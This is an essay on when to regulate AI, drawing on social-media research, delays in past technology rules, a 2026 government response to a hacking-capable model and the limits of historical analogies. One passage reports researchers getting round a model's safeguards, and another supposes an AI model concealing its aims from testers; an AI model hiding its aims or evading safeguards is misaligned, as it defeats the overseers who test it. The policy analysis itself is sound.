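If social media did little damage, Congress lost little by waiting, even if the companies became powerful in the meantime. Four witnesses told senators that AI is even more dangerous for children than social media, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. One of them, the psychologist Jean Twenge, has long argued that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. But senators choose who testifies, and researchers as a whole are more divided than these witnesses.

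Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. This is a correlation, so it could understate or overstate the effect. Two other studies come closer to showing cause. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and economists who compared colleges before and after found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. In 2018, researchers paid adults to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the adults became slightly happier.

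In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some young people are seriously harmed. The average effect can be small even when a minority suffers severe harm. The verdicts in lawsuits brought by families don't settle the scientific question, because a jury decides whether a company is liable to particular people, not how its product affects everyone.

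The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the senators' lesson. Congress probably should have required platforms to share data with researchers and protect children much earlier, when the burden would have been small. It is much less clear that the delay was a disaster. People who use social media to argue for early rules against catastrophic AI need other evidence that the loss, L, would be large.

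### What would count as lock-in for AI

Neither a company's wealth nor its number of users is enough to show lock-in. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and brought it back within days because users who were attached to it protested, but it still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Like a website adding encryption, OpenAI could act alone, because it ran the model on its own servers.

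Lock-in is more likely where many parties have to change together. AI agents increasingly deal with other companies' software and with each other, and they need common standards for proving their identity and permissions. In November 2024 Anthropic published a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The first version had no common method of checking permission to connect, and its developers added one four months later. A similar repair could take decades once banks, hospitals and governments have built systems that depend on the old version.

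Political action has started earlier with AI than it did with the internet and social media. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to ban AI companions for children in April 2026. AI companies' positions have also shifted back and forth as the companies succeeded, rather than simply hardening. In 2023 Altman asked for a licensing agency at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Two years later he told Cruz's committee that he wanted AI to repeat the internet's success in America, and in September 2026 he supported a slowdown.

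The legal choice most likely to become permanent is a federal law that bars stricter state rules and has no end date. It would take the power to correct mistakes away from fifty state legislatures and leave it with Congress, which has made one major change to Section 230 in thirty years. People who want to wait for better evidence have as much reason to oppose such a law as people who want strict rules now, because it would make that evidence harder to act on.

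## How long rules took to arrive, and whether AI leaves that long

Better evidence about AI is useful only if lawmakers can act on it before the harm is done. Their record with earlier technologies gives a rough idea of how long they take. In the table below, numbers in brackets are years since the technology first worked or first reached the public. The first binding rule is the earliest one that any government in the place named made for that technology. The first effective rule is the earliest one with working enforcement against the businesses, laboratories or governments behind the technology.

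| Technology | Start | First binding rule | First effective rule | Effective delay with another start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807, first lasting commercial service | 1826, Alabama (19) | 1852, federal law (45) | 41 from the first steamboat on the western rivers |
| Cotton mills, Britain | 1771, Richard Arkwright's mill at Cromford | 1802 (31) | 1833 (62) | 48 from the first steam-powered cotton mill |
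| Cars, US | 1893, the Duryea brothers' first car | 1901, Connecticut (8) | 1966, federal safety act (73) | 58 from Ford's Model T |
| Aircraft, US | 1903, the Wright brothers' flight | 1911, Connecticut (8) | 1926, Air Commerce Act (23) | 12 from the first scheduled airline |
| Nuclear weapons, worldwide | 1945, first test | 1963, ban on most kinds of test (18) | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect (25) | 32 from the discovery of fission |
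| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, Boyer and Cohen's method | 1976 (3) | 1976 (3) | 4 from the first spliced DNA |
| Social media, Europe | 2004, launch of Facebook | 2017, Germany (13) | 2023, EU rules for the largest platforms (19) | 26 from SixDegrees, an early network |

The median delay is 13 years for a binding rule and 25 for an effective one. Measuring from when a technology comes into wide use usually shortens the delay, and is arguably fairer, because an invention that hardly anyone owns can't hurt many people.

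The choice of end date can matter even more. Someone who thinks careful driving matters more than car design would end the count at Connecticut's 1901 law, which set enforceable speed limits, and put the delay for cars at 8 years instead of 73. Counting America's own Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would cut the delay for nuclear weapons to one year. Social media in the United States has no end date yet, unless the narrow 2018 law on sex trafficking counts.

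### Aircraft and cars

For more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' flight, people in most American states could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a licence. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Aircraft makers had lobbied for the Act because they thought the public would not fly until somebody vouched for the planes' safety.

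Car makers had no such reason to want regulation, since people bought cars anyway. States set speed limits and licensed drivers but mostly left car design to the manufacturers. Yet in the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of crash victims, was already urging manufacturers to pad their dashboards.

Congress passed the safety act in September 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused the car industry of neglecting safety and General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him. By then more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads, and about 50,000 more were dying each year. The first federal standards, which covered seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash, applied from 1968.

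Deaths per mile had already fallen by about three-quarters since 1921, much as steamboats had become safer before the 1852 law. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Most later evidence is against him. Federal researchers estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, although manufacturers would have added some of that technology without a law.

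### Rules that followed disasters

Explosions came before both federal steamboat laws, and crashes shaped much of later aviation law. Congress created an independent air safety board in 1938, three years after an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts deaths in civil aviation since it began at about 185,000. Investigators worked out the cause of each crash, and the industry then fixed it. For example, pilots got an alarm for landing gear they had forgotten to lower only after some had landed with the gear up.

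A disaster leads to a good law most quickly when somebody has already drafted it. In 1933 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped write a bill to replace a weak 1906 drug law, but the bill stalled in Congress for years. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children. By the following June, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Even people who think it is too soon to pass AI laws therefore have a reason to draft them early.

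A disaster can also expose an outdated rule. British regulations from 1894 set the number of lifeboats a ship had to carry by its tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, legally needed only 16 boats. It carried 20, with room for about half the people on board, when it sank in 1912.

Some rules came without a disaster. The biologists of the 1970s acted on a fear that never came true, and the factory inspectors of 1833 came after a long campaign about everyday conditions. Singh argues in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After* that AI will have no equivalent of Hiroshima, because most of its harms will build up gradually and look normal at each step. That is plausible for lost jobs or growing dependence on machines, but much less plausible for a cyberattack on a power grid. If he is right, the best guides are mills, cars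 and social media, whose harms also built up gradually and which took 62, 73 and 19 years respectively to get effective rules.

Officials can fail to heed a warning even after a disaster. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* describes a pattern of aviation disasters that well-placed people had predicted. One example is the Boeing 737 Max. After the first crash, in October 2018, the American regulator estimated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months later and killed 157 people.

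### How quickly AI laws have arrived

AI laws look fast compared with these cases if measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. China's rules on generative AI took effect nine months later. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, to take effect in 2027.

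If we count from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods of recognising images, the EU took about 12 years to pass its AI law, close to the median time for a binding rule.

It is too early to call any of these laws effective. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous release. *The Mythos Boomerang* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to the Commission's proposal to delay many of the rules on high-risk AI. Those rules are now due to take effect five years after ChatGPT's release.

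### A century of change in a decade

The number of years that past rules took to arrive is a poor guide if AI speeds up technological change. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that there is a good chance this will start soon.

They compare two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. For AI, they estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research. But if AI one day did as much research as all human scientists together, total research effort would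 rise from 2 to about 26 within a year, counting human effort as 1.

Those trends can't continue forever, because of limits on electricity, chips and data. Still, in a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, they would expect very rapid progress even if computing power stopped growing soon and AI never learned to improve itself.

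To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

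At that speed, technology would change as much in the 25 years a legislature usually took to pass an effective rule as it once did in 250, and the rule would address technology that was long out of date. Even the three years between ChatGPT and SB 53 would bring as much change as thirty years did before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave many problems for superintelligent advisers to solve later, provided those advisers are trustworthy. Their exceptions are problems that arrive before the advisers, opportunities that close early, decisions that set precedents, and solutions that take a long time to put in place. New weapons, for example, may arrive before the advisers. An agreement to share power has to be made before anyone has won it, for much the same reason that al-Salih's heir and his officers could not trust each other's promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread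 data centres and chip production across several democracies, and begin work on the rights of digital beings and on property in space. By the same reasoning, detailed rules for inventions that nobody has made yet can usually wait.

One objection, which they accept, is that progress will be uneven. AI should speed up mathematics and computer science most, and drug development much less, because its experiments take time. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that discoveries change little until organisations adopt them. A regulator might therefore have years to prepare for a new kind of medicine but only weeks for a new kind of cyberattack.

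AI could also help governments work faster, by drafting laws or testing other AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for this, but expect human thinking and institutional timetables to still limit how fast governments can act. Much of their case for acting early depends on how much of the gap AI advice would close, which they don't estimate.

Fast change would also make early rules go out of date sooner. Britain's lifeboat scale was 18 years old when the *Titanic* sank. If change had been ten times as fast, the scale would have been just as outdated in under two years. In the decision model, acceleration lowers w, the chance of warning in time. But it also lowers a, the share of the loss that early rules avert, at least for technical rules. The best response may be to give an agency its powers before they are needed and let it update the technical details.

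### What governments did about Mythos in 2026

Ball's prediction that governments act fast when they feel threatened was tested in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Eight days later two British ministers warned companies in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

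By 5 May a US government testing centre had voluntary agreements to examine five leading developers' models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that new models might have to be proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House planned to issue an order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute, after tech executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. The next day, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately been alarmed by the slow progress. The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),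 also states that nothing in the section on new models authorises compulsory licensing.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with stronger safeguards. Three days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

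Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June but reserved the right to bring them back, according to Baran (2026). It cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July.

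In early August, officials reportedly finished the review framework that the June order had called for, but they did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret on 13 October.

### A fast response without preparation

People who would rather wait can fairly claim that the US government intervened without a disaster, and only 66 days after Bessent's meeting, whereas the shortest delay in the table is three years. Defenders also used the time well. According to *The Mythos Boomerang*, Firefox's makers fixed 423 security bugs in April, 271 of them found by Mythos, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

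But that time existed because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back. In a British government test that simulated an attack on a company's network, Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Results published less than three weeks later showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing so in two of ten. If a less careful company had built such a model first, the public could have had the same abilities before the bankers met.

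Just Security points out that the president also could not have ordered compulsory reviews without authority from Congress, because the courts would have blocked them. Export controls were a poor substitute because they applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a British hospital would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames earlier complacency. PYMNTS quotes him as saying there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". His former role means he is not a neutral judge, but there is some evidence for his view. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's revoked order of 2023. Officials were partly restarting work that the government had dropped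 sixteen months earlier.

Opponents of regulation can point to the intervention's drawbacks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. But the company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, which opposes Trump, wants such a law too, because secret criteria would let a president favour companies he likes.

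In the decision model, these events support a fairly high w for dangers that testers can demonstrate. They also suggest that preparation could have lowered K′, the loss from late rules. Hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate, because a tester can show a bank the hole in its own software. If an AI model concealed its aims, testers would have nothing comparable to show officials.

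## What a historical analogy can and cannot show

Nobody can demonstrate a takeover by an AI that doesn't exist yet, so people who argue about such dangers often turn to history. Critics reply that a few good stories prove nothing. Whether the critics are right depends on how people found the stories and what conclusion they use them to support.

### The armies nobody writes about

Suppose that 100 rulers hired foreign armies and 5 of the armies revolted, but chroniclers wrote only about those 5. A modern reader would think that hired armies always revolt, even though only 5 per cent of them did.

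That mistake can reverse a decision. A reader who has heard only of revolts might set p, the chance that the danger is real, close to 1. With the decision model's other original figures unchanged, he should act now unless w, the chance of warning in time, is above about 0.48. A reader who knows about all 100 armies sets p at 0.05. Early rules would then save him an expected 15 and cost him 20, so he should wait whatever w is.

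Leaving out the armies that didn't revolt also makes it hard to find out why the others did. Suppose that in 4 of the 5 revolts the employer had just cut the soldiers' pay. If 40 of the 100 employers made such cuts, 10 per cent of the cuts were followed by a revolt, compared with under 2 per cent where pay stayed the same, so pay cuts seem to make revolt more likely. But if 80 employers made them, the rate is 5 per cent with or without a cut, so the cuts made no difference. A reader who knows only about the 5 revolts can't tell which is true. The real mutinies in this debate raise the same problem, since most of them also followed an attempt to cut the soldiers' pay, numbers or independence.

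Selection can hide dangers too. No historical record could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. The absence of such a case is therefore weak evidence that one can't occur.

### What a real count would need

To find how often hired armies revolted, a historian would have to list every contract, including the uneventful ones. The archives of some Italian cities might make this possible for a few centuries. She would then have to decide what counts as a revolt. Some soldiers seized the state, but others only refused to fight until their pay arrived, or burned villages to get a better contract. She would also have to choose between counting revolts per contract and per year, because an army that serves for thirty years has more opportunities to revolt than one that serves for a summer.

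The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. The world had roughly 145 independent countries on average over that period, so a typical country faced an attempt about once in twenty years. Some countries had many attempts and others none, but this average is still a much better starting point than a list of famous mutinies for estimating how often soldiers turn on governments.

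The base rate of success for early rules would be harder to estimate. The list of cases would have to include rules against dangers that never appeared, and people have forgotten most of those rules. Researchers would also have to judge what would have happened without each rule.

AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, has looked for cases of people acting early on a risk, and for technologies that people chose not to pursue despite having something to gain. Human cloning is a good candidate for the second kind of case. Scientists cloned a sheep thirty years ago, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. One such case would refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. But a search for examples can't show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted the times people tried to hold back and failed.

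Researchers have found few clear historical examples of successful early action. Two of the most famous candidates, Szilárd's secrecy and the biologists' pause of 1974, looked doubtful after Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, studied them.

### How a comparison changes people's minds

People can also be swayed by a comparison that has no bearing on the question. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

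Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in railway boxcars. Another had reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. These details had no bearing on the decision, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response. The groups were small and the crisis was imaginary, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Phrases like "arms race" and "Manhattan Project" might similarly influence people thinking about AI.

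Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, are more optimistic about how people use a past case once it comes to mind. They review evidence that superficial likenesses largely determine which case people think of, but that people can then compare the causes at work quite well. In the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War, they asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and to match the other participants with people and countries from the Second World War. Of the 42 students whose answers they analysed in detail, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only 8 mixed the two pairings.

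The students reasoned consistently but drew two different stories from one analogy. The difference matters for timing, because Churchill had called for resistance to Hitler years before the war, while the United States under Roosevelt entered it only after Japan attacked. Someone who accepts the comparison between AI and the Mamluks must similarly choose whether the soldiers stand for the AI systems or for the companies that supply them.

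American leaders have often used one war as a guide to another. In July 1950 President Truman told Congress that the lesson of the 1930s was to meet aggression firmly, and asked it to support a war in Korea. Officials in the 1960s cited Korea as a reason to fight in Vietnam. In 1991 opponents of the Gulf War cited Vietnam, while its supporters cited Hitler. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) notes that people were still citing the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich in 1938 when President Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory.

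In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong concludes that historical analogies helped to shape American policy in Vietnam as well as to sell it. In public, officials talked mostly about Korea and Munich, and hardly ever about France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954. In private, they brought up the French defeat nearly as often as Korea. The Korean War suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that China might join the war if the United States went too far. So President Johnson chose a limited war over the heavier attacks that some advisers wanted.

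Some of those advisers did look for differences. In October 1964 George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, wrote a memorandum explaining why South Vietnam was not Korea. South Korea had a stable government, for example, and the United Nations had backed its defence. Ball's colleagues were unmoved. The following June the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, listed differences between the French war and the American one and decided that the French defeat was a poor guide. One difference was that the American public supported the war, which was true in 1965 but much less so by 1968. A difference between two cases can disappear, so people who rely on one need to keep checking that it still holds.

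More recent experiments suggest that analogies usually have a modest influence. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) gave people one of two lessons about the origins of the Second World War, either that Europe had treated Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or that it had treated Hitler too leniently at Munich. Participants then read an invented news article describing American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either tough or conciliatory. The researchers expected people to predict a worse outcome when the policy resembled the mistake they had just read about.

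Across four experiments, two of them about other events, historical comparisons had a tiny average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the average was 0.24. Most voters and many lawmakers know little about how AI works, so comparisons may influence them more than they influence specialists.

In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) found a clearer effect when a president used a historical analogy. In three experiments with 4,444 Americans, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned arguments, such as expert advice.

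There is also evidence that politicians choose a policy first and a historical analogy afterwards. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, studied how members of Congress used analogies to Munich and Vietnam in the Gulf crisis. Contrary to much earlier research, they concluded that members mostly used these analogies to justify positions they already held. A fair test of someone who cites history on AI is whether they would change their mind if the comparison turned out to be bad.

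All this research is about foreign policy or football. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling some people about the atomic bomb and others about steam engines, then asking both groups how soon they would regulate AI. This would measure how each story influences people's answers, but researchers would still have to study the history to find out which story is the better guide.

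### Uses that need less likeness

Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons but does not claim that the two are very similar. She argues that most objections to the comparison assume that researchers want to copy nuclear policy, whereas many of the 43 works she reviewed use nuclear history in other ways.

Some historical analogies supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combine a model of an arms race with a model of a patent race, where the first to finish has an advantage. They find that spending on AI safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The idea for the model may have come from the Cold War, but researchers can check its assumptions against what AI companies do. A poor analogy can therefore lead to a good hypothesis, as long as someone tests the hypothesis independently of the analogy.

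Other works use history to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. The United States once offered to put its atomic bombs under international control, so a similar offer for AI is at least conceivable. This is a sensible use of history, but it supports only the claim that governments might consider such an offer, not that they would accept it or that it would work.

Hatz also thinks that history can warn people about what will fail, and that differences between nuclear technology and AI can make these warnings more useful. This is true when a nuclear policy worked because of something that AI lacks, such as a material like uranium that inspectors can weigh. But someone who says that a plan for AI will fail because the Baruch Plan failed is using an ordinary analogy, and has to show that the same cause is at work, such as a rival that sees the plan as an attempt to keep it behind.

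Her review has its own selection problem because it included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. A scholar who studied that history and found nothing useful would probably not have written such a work. The 43 works therefore show how people use the comparison, but not how often it helps.

The bomb is also only one of many comparisons. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published a survey of 55 analogies for AI. Hatz takes several examples from Maas's work, including fire, climate change and a first meeting with aliens. With so many available, almost anyone can find one that fits the policy they already prefer. The choice of analogy can have legal consequences, as it did when American judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

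### Deciding in advance which features matter

Analysts can limit this freedom by deciding, before they choose a historical case, which features of a technology should determine the comparison. Vermeer rates four technologies on the same four traits.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
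| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He thinks the most useful precedent depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can control, he thinks parts of the nuclear system would suit it. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to the industry's own standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers the genetic engineers' approach, in which trusted scientific organisations helped researchers agree on rules. He treats encryption as a warning against trying to control software by law.

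Vermeer's method of comparing technologies on four yes-or-no traits improves on arguing from a favourite story. Two people who disagree about AI can agree on which precedent would apply under which conditions, then look for evidence about those conditions. But four traits allow 16 combinations, and Vermeer's examples cover only four of them, with one technology each. With so few cases, nobody can tell which trait made a policy work. Some of the ratings are also open to dispute. For example, he rates genetic engineering "no" for military uses because of how people saw the field at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was already starting to use genetic engineering in biological weapons then.

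The method is less helpful for deciding when to act. AI already fits two of Vermeer's descriptions, because the most advanced models need enormous data centres while anyone can download somewhat weaker ones. A government that waits to learn which description is right may find it should have started building a nuclear-style system years earlier. Vermeer quotes Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", and recommends watching developments and being ready to adapt.

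Comparing two similar technologies can reveal more about causes than comparing either with AI. Issues in Science and Technology contrasts the lie detector with fingerprint analysis. Police wanted both for solving crimes. Fingerprint examiners had to follow common standards, and experts revised their methods after well-known mistakes, but the lie detector spread through private business with little oversight. Oversight is a plausible reason fingerprints have the better reputation today. Another is that fingerprints were more reliable from the start, and a single pair of cases can't separate the two explanations.

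### Neustadt and May's method, applied to an AI agency

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May based their advice that officials list likenesses and differences partly on cases where an analogy had misled people. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme. No pandemic followed, and the vaccine had probably caused a few hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people.

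While officials were still considering the vaccine plan, the public health expert Russell Alexander asked what new evidence would change their minds about going ahead. He didn't get a clear answer. The government could have produced the vaccine early and stored it until the disease began to spread. Neustadt and May later made "Alexander's question" part of their method.

Their method can be applied to a short argument for founding an international AI agency now, before governments agree on any limits. The argument is that governments founded the IAEA long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency was ready when the treaty required inspectors.

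Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. The United States and China lead the field, and no treaty limits what they build. It is unclear whether inspectors could recognise dangerous work inside a data centre, or whether either country would let them in. The argument depends on the assumptions that governments will eventually agree on limits and that an agency founded now would suit whatever they agree on.

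| Likeness or difference | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Like: two rivals lead, and each distrusts the other | Supports it, since both could use a neutral inspector |
| Like: the most dangerous work needs scarce materials or equipment | Supports it strongly, since inspectors have something to count |
| Like: other countries want the civilian benefits | Supports it, since they might accept inspection in return for access |
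| Unlike: a finished AI model is a file that people can copy | Weakens it for finished models, but much less for training |
| Unlike: private companies lead the development of AI | Weakens it slightly, though the IAEA also inspects privately owned power stations |
| Unlike: AI has had no Hiroshima | Makes an agency harder to found, but no less useful |
| Unlike: AI changes much faster | Gives a reason to start sooner, but also makes inspection methods go out of date |

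An argument from historical analogy also has to explain what caused the earlier result. Founding the IAEA early, for example, helped because its staff had time to learn on small tasks, such as its first inspection, of a research reactor in Norway in 1962. An AI agency could gain experience in the same way by checking the chips in a few data centres whose owners volunteered.

The choice of example matters here too, because the IAEA is the early agency that people remember. The UN's atomic energy commission of 1946 also came before any agreement, and it achieved nothing. The IAEA itself failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared.

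The history gives some support to the narrower argument that a small agency should start soon, so that inspectors can practise on data centres before a treaty depends on their work. It offers very little evidence that such an agency could stop dangerous models from spreading once they exist.

Alexander's question has a fairly clear answer here. If developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, inspectors would have no scarce resource to count, and the comparison would lose the similarity it most depends on.
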